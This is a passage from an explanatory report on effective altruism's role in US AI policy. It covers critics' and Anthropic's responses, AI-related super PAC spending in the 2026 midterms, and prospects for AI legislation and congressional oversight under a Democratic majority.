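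Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism was more conciliatory. He told AFP, in the report the Khaleej Times carried, that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that its members could explain them better. He saw the attention as an opportunity, and said attendance at October's EA Global conference in New York showed a recovery after several hard years. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, accepted that a movement without a spokesperson sometimes fails to tell its own story, but still thought it was better off without one.

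Neither man disputed that the movement had influenced the debate about AI, and Hoeijmakers said it was "really influencing the world". Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at the conference, recalled finding the interest in AI off-putting at first, but now believed that nobody would take the danger seriously without the people who had worked on it early. The movement's supporters and its enemies in Washington agree that it mattered a great deal, though both have a motive to say so.

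Anthropic distanced itself from effective altruism. The Amodeis had already issued denials, and Curi and Caputo quote Amanda Askell, a philosopher who has worked at the company since its early days, as saying that effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization". Amodei has also drawn attention to AI's benefits. This was a weak reply to the memo, because it addressed labels when the memo's questions were about family and money, but it was a sufficient reply to the argument over policy, since the case for slowing down rests on what AI agents can do.

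### Critics outside Trump's circle

A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company was also hostile to the movement, telling Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous" and that their claims about AI safety were false. Financial interest may have played a part. Huang and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, made less personal objections and tried to promote a more hopeful account of AI.

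Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, wants AI to be safe but thinks the movement's allies are going about it badly. In *The Flood*, he argues that money for AI safety reaches Washington through too few organisations, which all follow the same strategy. His main example is the bill by Trahan and Obernolte, which would have strengthened the government's centre for testing AI models. The advertisements against Trahan left out the bill's safety provisions and linked the loss of state laws to murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children.

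Leicht traces this to the alliance that defeated the moratorium on state laws in 2025. Unions and children's charities joined it to protect state laws, and most would never give up those laws in exchange for rules about advanced AI. Safety groups also expect to get a better bill if they wait. Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway. He worries more that politicians with new ideas will keep quiet for fear of similar advertisements. He expects the problem to grow when AI companies sell shares to the public and their newly rich employees look for places to donate.

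### The November election

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November, as St. George (2026), in *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*, reported the next morning. The Associated Press called the Senate after a Democratic win in Iowa, according to NDTV Profit's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026). These were the two AI networks' results in the first tallies:

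| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future had a higher success rate mostly because it backed candidates in safe seats. Its allies took a bigger risk in South Carolina, where they spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, on the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points. Public First could count among its winners Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI bills, and Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's.

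Some winning candidates disagreed with the donors who had funded their campaigns. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails".

Voters' distrust of AI helped the Democrats, but few people voted on the issue of superintelligence. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) emphasised anger over data centres. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) found the same anger in Texas and Ohio, where Democrats used it against sitting Republicans. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Wiblin would have liked to claim a larger role for AI, but ranked it only fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash.

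Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia did bring up extinction in his victory speech, saying that technology magnates were building bunkers while warning that their own creation might end humanity. He used the companies' warning against them, which neither Sacks nor the signatories of the 2023 statement had in mind.

Passing a new law remains difficult. By Wiblin's later count, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House. Even if they all agreed, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks that narrower measures, such as protection for whistleblowers or tighter controls on chip exports, could pass, and that Congress could attach others to spending bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign.

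Committees can hold hearings without such a majority. From January, Democratic committee chairs can demand documents and make company executives testify under oath, and Senator Ed Markey has promised a great many subpoenas. Wiblin wants the chairs to ask what models the companies are training and whether they have withheld embarrassing safety test results. Anthropic would have to answer those questions along with OpenAI.
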